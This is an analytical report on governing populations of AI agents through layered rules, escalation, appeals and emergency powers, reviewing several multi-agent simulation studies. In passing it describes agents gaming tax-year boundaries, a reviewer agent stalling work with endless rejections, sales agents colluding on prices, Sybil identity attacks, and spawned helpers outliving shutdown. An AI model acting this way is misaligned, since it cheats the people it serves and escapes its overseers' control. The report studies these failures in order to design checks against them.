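Slow layers can oversee a large population only if they ignore most of the detail. Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues point out in *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems* that every level therefore lacks some knowledge. Lower levels know the details of a small area, and higher levels have a broad view without the details. If a team of 25 agents is using 100 processors, each agent may be using four, or two agents may be using 50 each while the rest are idle. A committee that receives only the total can't tell which agents a cut would affect.

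This gap affects which level should make the final decision. Diaconescu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In a top-down arrangement, higher levels can override lower ones, which makes coordination easier but may impose limits that are unworkable for a unit. In a bottom-up arrangement, higher levels only make recommendations. This can work for ants, but inventive, self-interested agents may exploit the shared information. Language-model agents can be inventive, so binding limits are safer than advice. In the third arrangement, which they call "yoyo", higher levels send proposals down and lower levels send objections back up until they reach a decision.

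The pool could run one such round. The committee would publish draft quotas on Monday, take objections until Wednesday and set the final quotas on Friday. This would bring in details that the totals leave out but add four days of delay. *Multi-Scale Feedbacks for Large-Scale Coordination in Self-Systems* compares hierarchies in fields from molecular biology to human organisations and proposes a common design pattern, but notes that a general theory is still missing.

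A slow layer can also distort the evidence that a faster one uses. Fernandez shows that an agent with more access than expected may encounter unfamiliar situations and act differently. The behaviour monitor can then report drift, although the agent would always have acted that way in those situations. The committee should therefore report every quota increase to the usage review, so that the review can adjust what counts as normal.

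A layer may decide cases alone within the limits passed down to it, but must send other cases to the layer above. In Fernandez's design, the first two layers can each allow, escalate or deny a request, and the stricter decision prevails. Escalation suits actions that are irreversible but not urgent, since the agent can wait while a person reviews the request.

The upper layer's time limits how often the programs can escalate cases. If the committee spends its whole weekly hour on escalated cases and needs six minutes for each, it can decide ten. With 100,000 requests a week, the programs could escalate only one in 10,000. If they escalated more, cases would pile up, and the committee would be tempted to approve them without reading them.

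### Appeals and emergency powers

Escalation happens before a decision, whereas an appeal challenges one that a layer has already made. In Ghoroghi's building, the operating agent can appeal to an independent audit body, where people decide the case and can examine the verifier's record of past errors. If the verifier was wrong, the building's rules provide compensation. No human body could hear an appeal within the 60 seconds the grid allows, so it can't save that day's plan, but it can lead to a more accurate model or error margin before the next request.

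An appeal body also needs to be independent of whoever made the decision. Törnberg warns that appeals may otherwise repeat the original bias. In the pool, the committee could hear appeals against the two programs' decisions. Appeals against the committee's own decisions could go to three team leaders chosen by lot from teams with no stake in the case.

In an emergency, a fast layer may need more power than it should normally have. The governance graph limits one harsh power, suspension, in two ways. Suspensions end automatically after a set time, such as five rounds, and the Controller can impose one only after enough suspicious rounds in a row. It rejected 244 suspension requests because there had been too few such rounds, and carried out 12.

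The same limits could apply to emergency powers. Suppose a faulty update makes hundreds of agents flood the pool, and the usage review responds by pausing all new jobs for two hours. If the pause ended before anybody with wider powers had looked at the problem, the flood would resume. How long an emergency power lasts should therefore depend on how quickly the next layer can respond. A committee that meets weekly can't respond within two hours, so one member would have to be on call, with the power to extend the pause until the next meeting.

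The usage review must not be able to extend the pause itself, because it could then keep the pool closed indefinitely. A separate program that the review can't edit should end the pause. At its next meeting, the committee would have to lift any extended pause or replace it with an ordinary rule that teams can appeal.

### Checking lower rules against higher ones

Whenever the committee changes a rule, somebody has to check that the new rule complies with the charter. This is easy for numerical limits, because a program can reject any quota outside the permitted range. Abstract rules are harder to check, because the charter and the lower rule may use different terms.

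*Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral dissertation, develops a framework for this problem called PARAGon. It connects the concrete terms of lower rules to the abstract terms of higher ones through statements of the form "A counts as B in context C", an idea from the philosopher John Searle. For instance, a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union. PARAGon then checks whether following a lower rule could ever violate a higher one. King's examples include the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Data Retention Directive.

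Suppose the pool's charter forbids cutting off a team without a hearing. The committee adopts a rule that takes away all of a team's processors for three days after its third violation. If more than 24 hours without processors counts as being cut off under the rule book, a program can infer that the new rule breaks the charter. PARAGon also searches for the smallest changes that would restore compliance while staying close to the designers' intent. Here, it might shorten the penalty to 24 hours or require a hearing first.

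King also formalised the rules for when a rule change is valid. This is difficult because one change can alter the conditions on which later changes depend. The definition of a team leader, for example, belongs in the charter, because if the committee could redefine the term, it could change who votes on the charter without amending it.

This kind of formal check covers the rules as written, not what agents do. It also depends on people choosing sensible definitions. If the threshold for being cut off had been a week instead of 24 hours, the three-day penalty would have passed the check. King designed PARAGon for sensor networks with different owners, where many of the relevant terms describe measurable things. Terms such as "fair" or "legitimate" would leave more to human judgement.

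### A design for the computing pool

The table below applies these ideas to the imaginary pool, including the fix for split jobs. Teams can give hours to one another, and the usage review now checks for overuse that a team spreads across several agents. Only the charter layer can change the rules that define its own powers. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has tested this combination.

| Layer | Task | Evidence | Tempo | Powers | Who can amend its rules |
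|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request check | Keep each agent within fixed limits | The request and the processors the agent already holds | Checks every request in 5 milliseconds; each decision binds for that request | Refuse a request, or escalate an irreversible action | The committee, after a check against the charter |
| Usage review | Find overuse that single requests don't reveal | Each team's average usage over the past hour, its record of violations and recent quota changes | Every ten minutes; takes 5 seconds; restrictions last ten minutes | Restrict agents; in an emergency, pause new jobs for two hours | The committee, after a check against the charter |
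| Quota committee | Divide capacity and correct the rules of the two programs | Weekly totals for each team, a sample of individual cases, and appeals | Weekly; takes one hour; quotas last a week. One member is always on call | Set quotas from 50 to 150 hours, or higher if another team gives up the hours; decide escalated cases and appeals against the programs; extend a pause until the next meeting | Team leaders, by amending the charter |
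| Charter | Settle who may change which rules, and protect teams from the committee | A year's record of quotas, appeals and emergency pauses | Yearly; takes two months; amendments last at least a year | Change the committee's powers and procedures; provide a panel for appeals against the committee | Team leaders, by a two-thirds vote |

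## Can AI agents revise their own rules?

In the design above, programs apply the pool's rules, but only people can change them. That could become too slow if the pool grew much larger or conditions changed by the hour. A program could then set the quotas, or the agents could vote on their own rules. Researchers have tried both in small simulations.

### A tax-setter that learns above agents that learn

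Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner program to set taxes for agents that were themselves still learning. The agents were neural networks built for this one game, not language models. Four or ten of them gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses to earn coins. The planner chose a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shared out the revenue equally. Agents acted at every step, while the planner reset the rates once per tax year of 100 steps. Each run lasted ten tax years.

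Both levels used reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and repeating those that bring more reward. An agent's reward was its income after tax, minus its effort. The planner's reward was a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

When two levels learn at once, each can disrupt the other's learning. If a planner introduces a new tax, for example, different behaviour becomes profitable and the agents have to relearn. Until they do, the planner can tell little from their incomes about whether the tax works, and may change it again for the wrong reason. Inexperienced agents that pay high taxes may learn to stop working.

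Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. They gradually raised the agents' penalty for working from a low level, then phased in taxes, at first with largely random rates. The agents saw the current rates, so they learned to respond to many different tax schedules. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps, and both levels kept learning from then on. Social welfare fell while the random taxes were phased in and rose unevenly once the planner started to learn. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve.

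This is related to time-scale separation, but it let the agents practise with many tax schedules beforehand instead of slowing the planner. They could then respond quickly to a new schedule, so the planner's results reflected the tax more than the agents' unfamiliarity with it.

The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax when each person makes a single decision that affects nobody else. In that case, the planner's tax was almost the same as the formula's. In the main trading economy with four agents, the planner's tax beat the formula's by more than 8% on a welfare measure that gives extra weight to the poor, and by more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying these taxes to a real economy.

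The agents also learned to lower their tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns nothing and then 200 pays 60. The trick did not appear under a schedule modelled on the US income tax, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings are taxed more. It also depends on the boundary between tax years. The pool's weekly quotas create a similar boundary, so an agent could spend one quota late on Sunday and the next early on Monday.

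### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of writing a constitution for language-model agents. In one, the agents started without rules and voted on amendments every ten turns. Each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed by simple majority without debate. In the other, a search program wrote the rules in advance. It repeatedly used a language model to vary a set of rules, tested each version in the game and kept the better ones. These evolved rules stayed fixed. A third group of agents had no constitution.

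Each run put six agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, in one of three games. In a grid world that lasted 80 turns, two teams gathered materials for building projects and could attack or steal. The other two games lasted 40 turns each. In the trading game, agents swapped goods without knowing what the others needed. In the public goods game, each agent received ten tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. If all six agents contributed everything, each got 15 tokens. But an agent got back only a quarter of each token it contributed, so it earned more by keeping its tokens. Agents could also spend one token to destroy three of another agent's.

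Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent with the worst record. The score was half the group's productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survived, minus 0.2 times a measure of conflict. The eliminations limited it to about 0.6. Each figure below is the mean of ten runs, for a total of 180 runs. The last three rows come from a separate set of runs that varied the multiplier:

| Game | No constitution | Amended by vote | Evolved |
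|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules did best in the grid world and the original public goods game, and the differences in trading were no larger than chance would produce. The ranking reversed when the public goods multiplier fell to 0.75. Each agent would then have had ten tokens per round if all of them had contributed nothing, but agents following the evolved constitution still contributed everything and ended up with 7.5. Agents that voted under the new multiplier wrote rules that suited it better.

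This reversal is the study's most useful result for layered governance because it shows how much harm a fixed rule can do when conditions change. But the multiplier never changed during a run, so the experiment does not show that the voting agents would have noticed a change and repaired their rules when they no longer worked.

The comparison also favoured the evolved rules in two ways. First, Niranjani and colleagues selected them for their mean score on the same ten random seeds used in the comparison. Second, the evolved rules were direct commands, such as to contribute ten tokens each round, while the voted rules were policies that somebody would have had to administer, such as a deduction from anyone who contributed too little. Of the 30 constitutions that agents voted for, 29 contained such penalties, but no program collected them. Agents read the rules and decided whether to comply.

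Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that no voting group proposed that agents pay to punish one another, whereas the search did find such a rule. They take this as a sign that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. A simpler explanation, suggested by the 29 constitutions with penalties, is that the agents assumed someone else would do the enforcing.

It is also doubtful that punishment explains the success of the evolved rules. The paper reports no conflict in any public goods run, which by its appendix's definition means that nobody spent a token on punishment. Punishment could then have helped only as a threat. However, the published figures don't quite fit the report that nobody punished. With a multiplier of 1, contributions neither create nor destroy tokens, yet groups without a constitution ended about 13% poorer than those with evolved rules. Punishment is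 the only move that destroys tokens at that setting. If it caused the difference, the evolved rules may have helped partly by preventing needless punishment.

### Laws as code in a shared fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), a program enforces the rules that agents adopt. The experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery and must limit their catch. Such a group may settle into a pattern where everyone holds back or everyone overfishes. *Deep mechanism design*, an article on policies that AI systems learn, suggests that a planner could use incentives or penalties to steer a group towards restraint. In Rehm's version, the agents must write these incentives or penalties themselves.

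Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, move resources between agents and a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the group.

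A checking program runs each proposal on a copy of the game and rejects faulty ones, such as laws that create resources out of nothing. Its author gets up to two attempts to fix a faulty proposal. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents amend or repeal it. The agents cannot change the voting rule or the checks.

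Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs per model in each condition. A run counted as a success if the group completed all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if a member was removed by law.

| Lake | Sustainable catch | Five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Shrinking, with just enough fish overall | 32.5 at the end | 35 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
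| Fatally scarce | 28 at the end | 35 | 0 of 40 (0%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Overfishing is the only danger in the abundant lake, and any limit from seven to ten fish per agent prevents it without harming anyone. Nearly half of all proposals were catch limits, and about a third of those passed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most from having laws. Without them, all five of its groups emptied the lake, after fewer than three rounds on average, and with them four of the five succeeded.

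The overall benefit could be due to chance. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. Five of the eight models did better with laws, two did equally well with or without them, and Mistral Small 4 did worse.

### Why the agents could not save a dying lake

In the scarcest lake, the sustainable catch can support four agents but not five. Unless a larger group has savings, somebody has to leave or starve. The agents understood this well enough to write laws that removed members. They proposed 118 laws naming members who would have to leave immediately, but passed only two. The agents who would have had to leave voted for these laws 6% of the time, compared with 18% for those who would have stayed.

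Most of these laws were also drastic, since 91 of the 118 would have removed at least two agents. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents in its group, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That group was the only one of the 40 to succeed.

Under the game's rules, waiting makes the problem worse. The fish can replace at most half the stock each round, so each agent, which catches 7 fish a round, needs 14 in the lake to support it. A full lake of 56 supports four agents. If five agents keep catching 35 fish a round, the stock falls to 42 after one round and to 14 after two. A group without savings that could have survived by losing one member would have to lose four if it waited two rounds. Rehm's data fit this pattern. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until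 round six or later. The samples are small, and the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

Rehm then changed one feature at a time in the scarcest lake:

| Change | Successes | How the groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | By removing members |
| Models reason at length before answering | 11 of 40 | By removing members |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 6 of 40 | Mostly by removing members |
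| The treasury starts with 100 fish | 11 of 40 | In ten cases, by sharing out the reserve |

The counts of early and late removals above include these variants.

Five agents fall seven fish short each round in the shrunken lake, so the reserve of 100 fish would cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. But the agents still had to pass a law to share it out, and 29 of the 40 groups failed anyway. Longer reasoning helped by raising the share of proposals that passed from 24% to 62%. Giving one agent sole power removed the vote but helped less, so voting was not the only obstacle.

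#### How the ballot changed the vote

To find out why voters rejected removals, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and showed it to all eight models in different forms, collecting 2,382 usable votes. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the law would remove a named agent at once, compared with 55% when the same removal would happen in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Voters understood that the law would remove an agent, since two-thirds of them mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

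One possible explanation, based on Buchanan and Tullock's argument about general rules, is that agents accept a harsh law more readily if they don't know whom it will apply to. But anonymity accounts for only part of the effect, and delay mattered more. In a follow-up, a proposal to immediately remove a stated number of unnamed agents won 15% of votes, compared with 9% when the agents were named and 55% when the removal was delayed.

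A designer could use this to get necessary but painful rules adopted before a crisis. But a delayed rule may do nothing when the group needs it. Of the 66 delayed removal laws that agents enacted, only 24 came from runs in which agents later removed anyone.

Small changes in wording had even larger effects. In a separate test with the scarcest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Whoever writes the ballot therefore has power over the rules, so a charter should specify who writes it.

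### Forms of government on ordinary tasks

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, asked which arrangement of agents gets the most work done. They turned seven historical governments into instructions for who plans, reviews and carries out a task, with between five and ten agents in each, and added a single agent for comparison. They tested all eight with three language models. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on PinchBench, a set of 23 short office tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars:

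| Arrangement | How work moves | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Along a chain, with a monitor | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Along a chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Along a chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
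| United States | Five reviewers can each stop a task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Separate units work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters decide on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model did best under a different government. For example, the Tang arrangement ranked first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. On ClaweBench, a set of 104 longer tasks, the gap between best and worst shrank from nearly 60 to about 10 percentage points, and chains of agents did comparatively well.

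The Tang reviewer shows how a checking layer can stall work by rejecting it repeatedly. Tasks took about six steps on average with MiniMax, but with Kimi the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. A checking layer therefore needs a limit on how many times it can send work back, after which the case goes to a higher layer.

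Fei and colleagues propose that the share of stages devoted to review predicts such loops, but their results give this little support. The American arrangement had a much larger share of reviewers and did not loop, because its reviewers ended a task instead of returning it. Loops also do not explain the poor Tang result with Gemini, where tasks averaged fewer than six steps.

The largest gaps are too wide to be noise, but the exact rankings are less reliable. Each combination had only one full run, and a score near 50% on 23 tasks could have a standard error of about ten points. The arrangements also differed in the number of agents and the wording of role instructions, so structure alone may not explain the gaps.

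No government changed its rules during a run. Fei and colleagues suggest a further layer that would switch between arrangements as conditions change, but they did not build one. Their results give a reason for one, because replacing the agents' model can turn a good set of rules into a bad one. The pool's committee should therefore retest its rules whenever teams move their agents to a new model.

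### Small groups, short runs and shared models

None of these studies tests tempo, because none varied how often the rules could change:

| Study | Actions per chance to change the rules | Chances per run |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Economist* | 100 steps | 10 |
| *Internal vs. External*, voting groups | 10 turns | 4 or 8 |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | 1 round of fishing | Up to 12 |
| *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* | Rules stay fixed | None |

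Comparing studies can't isolate the effect of how often rules are revised, because the studies also differ in their games, models and voting rules. *The AI Economist* comes closest, but it found when the planner should start to learn, not how often it should act afterwards. A direct test would run the same fishery with votes every round, every third round and every sixth round.

Short runs make it hard to see whether agents learn from the rules they pass. In a 40-turn game with four votes, a group can adopt a rule, observe it for ten turns and correct it perhaps twice. In *Internal vs. External*, eliminations also left at most three voters by the fourth vote.

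Small groups may also be less decisive than large ones, because the gain in McCaul's model grows with the number of voters. If each voter has a 55% chance of supporting a law, about the rate for Rehm's delayed removals, the law passes about 59% of the time with five voters and more than 99% of the time with 1,001.

That calculation assumes independent votes, but agents that share a model may not vote independently. In GovSim-SelfGovern, a single model plays all five agents and writes the ballot summaries. When Rehm repeated the same ballot five times without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time.

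Mixing models may not be enough to make voters correct a poor choice. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes agents electing a manager. Groups that all ran the same model kept their first manager every time, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 elections. Some agents voted for challengers, but they split their votes among them, so the incumbent still came first. A run-off between the top two candidates would show how much of this stability comes from the voting rule and how much from the models.

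## What happens when no single owner governs all the agents?

The researchers in the rule-making experiments ran every agent, so any rule they enforced applied to all of the agents. The pool of processors has the same advantage, because one research organisation owns both the machines and the agents. When agents have different owners, each owner can still govern its own agents, but there may be nobody who can enforce a rule on all of them.

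Reid and colleagues sort such systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department, distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Layers | Who can enforce them | What owners can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner's rules and programs | The owner | Nothing is lost |
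| Federation | Each owner's rules, a common agreement, and shared infrastructure | Each owner for its own agents; the members or a platform for everything that passes between them | Inspect, test or correct one another's agents at will |
| Open network | Each owner's rules, and standards that some owners adopt voluntarily | Each owner for its own agents; nobody for all of them | Require an identity, exclude an offender for good, or halt the whole system |

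### From one owner to an open network

A single owner can log every action, link each agent to a responsible person, test the whole system before using it, and shut it down. The owner still has to build these controls. For example, if the owner shuts down an agent that has started helpers, the helpers may keep running unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. Reviewers can also fall behind, because agents act faster than people can read. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the owner adds reviewers, slows the system down or pauses the less important agents.

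Reid and colleagues say that an organisation moves from one situation to another by choosing where to deploy its agents, but that this can also happen by accident. For example, a company may build a customer-service agent for human customers, who then begin to send their own agents. The company's system now includes agents it does not govern, and it may not notice, because agents increasingly pass the tests meant to tell them from people.

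In a federation, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under common rules. The members may write these rules together, or a platform such as an online marketplace may set them. Suppose the research organisation opened its pool to two other institutes. The request check would still refuse a request for 200 processors, because it runs on the pool's own machines. But the committee could not read the other institutes' internal logs or change their agents' instructions. The charter would become a contract between three parties.

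The members can replace part of what they have lost. They can each sign a record of what their agents did, agree on what words such as "deadline" mean, test their agents together and name someone to settle disputes. The power to undo a decision is harder to replace. In an invented example from the same framework, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Somebody could cancel the order if it were inside one organisation, but because the deal is between two companies, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. One remedy is a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, which slows the fast layer so that a person has time to act.

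Owners may also be unwilling to use the controls they still have. If sales agents learn to keep prices high together, their owners profit and so have little reason to look for collusion. An owner that limits its agents' use of a shared resource may just leave more for other owners' agents. Reid and colleagues therefore want the common agreement to make such controls compulsory.

An open network has no common agreement that binds every owner. An organisation can restrict its own agents to a few harmless actions, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that have done the same, but neither gives it any power over the rest. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. If identities are that easy to create, one agent can register many times and recommend itself to others, which is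 known as a Sybil attack. It can also escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name.

Technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the proofs. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free service, began issuing security certificates automatically. Even if agents had such a service, withdrawing an agent's credentials would be difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check them that they are no longer valid. No single operator can stop a harmful tool that has spread across many platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered a wider halt would have legal protection.

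Parts of an open network can still be well governed. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the bank see that an agent made a purchase. An agent could be subject to strict common rules when it pays for something, even if no common rules cover how it chooses what to buy.

The framework is most useful for checking whether a proposed control has someone to operate it, and less useful for estimating how often things go wrong. Reid and colleagues consulted firms and the research literature, and found that few firms deliberately connect their agents to one another. Several of the failures they describe for open networks, such as agents taking control of the infrastructure they use, have not yet occurred on a large scale.

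### Which institutions would an internet-wide society of agents need?

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) treats the agents on the open internet as a society and looks for the institutions it lacks. Ruan bases the checklist on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, which gives sixteen institutions. They include bodies that check the quality of agents' skills, make laws, judge disputes and pass on values.

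Ruan then asks four yes-or-no questions about each institution: whether it has any infrastructure, whether it actually operates, whether it coordinates with the other institutions, and whether it rests on shared values. Ruan applied these questions to the agents, tools and websites around OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. At most 19% of the 64 answers (about 12) were yes, and other ways of scoring gave between 17% and 30%.

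The answers to the last two questions were no for all sixteen institutions, and most of the yes answers to the first two concerned infrastructure. For example, agents can already pay one another and publish new skills, but hardly anybody sets common goals for them or checks that they respect human values. Ruan argues that adopting five major governance frameworks at once, including the EU AI Act, would not fill the gap, because none of them connects the institutions to one another.

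The proposal also ranks the four functions: values should constrain norms, norms should constrain political decisions, and political decisions should constrain economic activity. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, where a temperature setting that uses almost no energy directs a furnace that uses a lot. The ranking resembles the one that puts constitutional rules above collective-choice rules, and those above operational rules, but it is based on which function directs which rather than on how fast each one acts.

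Ruan attributes several security failures to the missing institutions. One breach exposed 1.5 million agent access tokens, and an attack on the public skill registry involved 1,184 malicious skills. Better institutions might have prevented both, but so might ordinary security work. The scores can't show whether the missing institutions were the cause, because they come from a single group of related projects and there is no better-governed group to compare it with.

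The number of institutions also does not show whether they work, just as the number of rules did not for the Minecraft servers. Ruan presents the scheme as a way to organise a design and does not claim that agents would obey it. Deceptive agents would try to get around the institutions, so each one would need penalties or technical enforcement. Ruan says the case for all sixteen would be weaker if an agent society stayed cooperative and aligned with human values with fewer than eight.

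Ruan agrees with Reid and colleagues that it is better to build shared institutions early. Reid and colleagues expect identity systems and emergency stops to become expensive or impossible to add once large populations of agents depend on a network without them. Until these institutions exist, an agent that has been cheated may have no sanction except to stop dealing with the agent that cheated it.

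### When is a group worth joining?

*The Delegation Dilemma* works out when the threat of leaving is enough to keep those in charge honest. In its model, agents can act alone or form groups, in which delegates hand their decisions to a centre. Each group pays a fixed fee κ every round, split equally among all its members, including the centre. The fee could stand for the cost of a monitoring system or a licence.

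An agent that acts alone pays the whole fee. In a group of *m* members, a delegate pays only κ/*m*, but it also bears a private cost ℓ in every round because it no longer controls its own decisions. Joining an honest group is worthwhile if the two costs together are no more than the fee:

κ/*m* + ℓ ≤ κ

Solving this for *m* gives the smallest group worth joining:

*m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

If the fee κ is 1 and the loss from giving up control ℓ is 0.6, a group needs more than 2.5 members, so at least three. A delegate in a group of two would lose 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 a round, more than the 1 it would lose alone. In a group of three it would lose about 0.93. If the loss from giving up control were as large as the fee, no group would be worth joining.

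### How large can an accountable group be?

A centre can also exploit a delegate, which means taking an amount *d* from it in every round. The delegate can't leave until the lock-in period of *L* rounds is over. The game may also end earlier, because it continues after each round only with probability δ. A centre that exploits one delegate from the first round of the period therefore expects to gain

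*d*(1 + δ + δ² + … + δᴸ⁻¹) = *d*(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ)

With *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and *L* = 5, this comes to 1.96.

At the end of the period, the delegate notices and leaves with probability α. The centre then shares the fee with one member fewer, so its own share rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1). The difference is κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)] per round. This loss begins after *L* rounds and, in the model, lasts for the rest of the game, so its expected total is

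αδᴸκ / [*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − δ)]

The centre has no reason to exploit the delegate if the loss is at least as large as the gain. The factor 1 − δ cancels, which leaves

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [*d*(1 − δᴸ)]

With κ = 1 and α = 1, the right-hand side is 48.5. A group of seven passes, because 7 × 6 is 42, and a group of eight fails, because 8 × 7 is 56. The workable range is therefore three to seven members.

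The two limits pull in opposite directions because a larger group increases each member's total saving but reduces what one more member is worth to the centre. When a delegate leaves a group of three, the centre's share of the fee rises by a sixth of the whole fee. In a group of 30, it rises by only about a thousandth.

For the same reason, exploitation is hardest to deter when the centre exploits only one delegate. If it exploits several and they leave, each departure harms the centre more than the last. The main danger in a large group is therefore a centre that can get away with exploiting delegates one at a time.

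Better detection raises the upper limit only a little. If delegates noticed and left only half the time, the largest accountable group would have five members instead of seven, and if they did so a quarter of the time, four. The paper cites an experiment with members of Chilean fisheries that fits this part of the model. Fishers often formed one large coalition when monitoring was cheap, and many smaller ones without monitoring or central coordination.

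A population larger than the biggest accountable group needs several centres. Thirty agents in groups of three to seven need five to ten centres, and the thousand agents in the pool would need 143 to 333 in groups of the same size. The calculation shows only which arrangements are possible, and agents may not find them.

### Longer lock-in leaves fewer workable sizes

A longer lock-in period gives the centre more rounds to exploit a delegate and delays the consequences it faces for doing so. The other values in the table stay the same. The limits for up to 20 rounds come from *The Delegation Dilemma*. The row for 50 rounds and the last column are this report's calculations using the paper's formulas.

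| Lock-in period | Largest accountable group | Workable sizes | Fewest centres for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 16 | 3 to 16 | 2 |
| 5 rounds | 7 | 3 to 7 | 5 |
| 10 rounds | 5 | 3 to 5 | 6 |
| 20 rounds | 3 | 3 only | 10 |
| 50 rounds | 2 | None | None |

With a lock-in of 50 rounds, members can use the threat of leaving to restrain the centre only in a group of two, which nobody has a reason to join. By the same formula, once the lock-in is longer than 34 rounds, no group worth joining can restrain its centre this way.

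This conflicts with the stability that longer intervals can bring to a population that votes on its own conditions. A designer can ease the conflict by separating how long a rule stays in force from how long a member has to stay. The pool's charter could remain fixed for a year while teams were free to change centres every week. However, the model does not include any losses from switching. If every move interrupted a team's work, very short lock-in periods would be less attractive than they appear in the table.

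### Ten simulations with thirty agents

*The Delegation Dilemma* then tests how language-model agents play this game. Ten simulations each had 30 agents and lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. These agents all ran on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the study's two models. The values were the same as above, with a lock-in of five rounds. Detection was perfect, and every exploited delegate had to leave its centre at the end of the epoch.

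Between epochs, centres could resign and delegates could leave. Free agents could volunteer to become centres, and one volunteer, chosen at random, became a new centre. The remaining free agents then joined a centre or stayed independent. In five simulations, one agent began as the centre of all the others. In the other five, all agents began free and could join a first centre chosen at random from the volunteers. The second setup was more voluntary, but neither began with more than one centre.

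| Result | One centre for everyone at the start | All agents free at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of three to seven members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

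The paper counts an epoch as polycentric if it has two workable groups. By that test, 117 of the 200 epochs were polycentric, with between 8 and 15 in each simulation. The arrangement never settled. Agents moved towards larger groups to save on the fee, the centres exploited them, and the groups broke up and formed again. Some groups grew to 14 members, twice the limit for an accountable group.

These figures do not show that the agents governed themselves well. The test requires only two workable groups, but thirty agents would need at least five for every agent to belong to one. In both kinds of simulation, agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of workable size.

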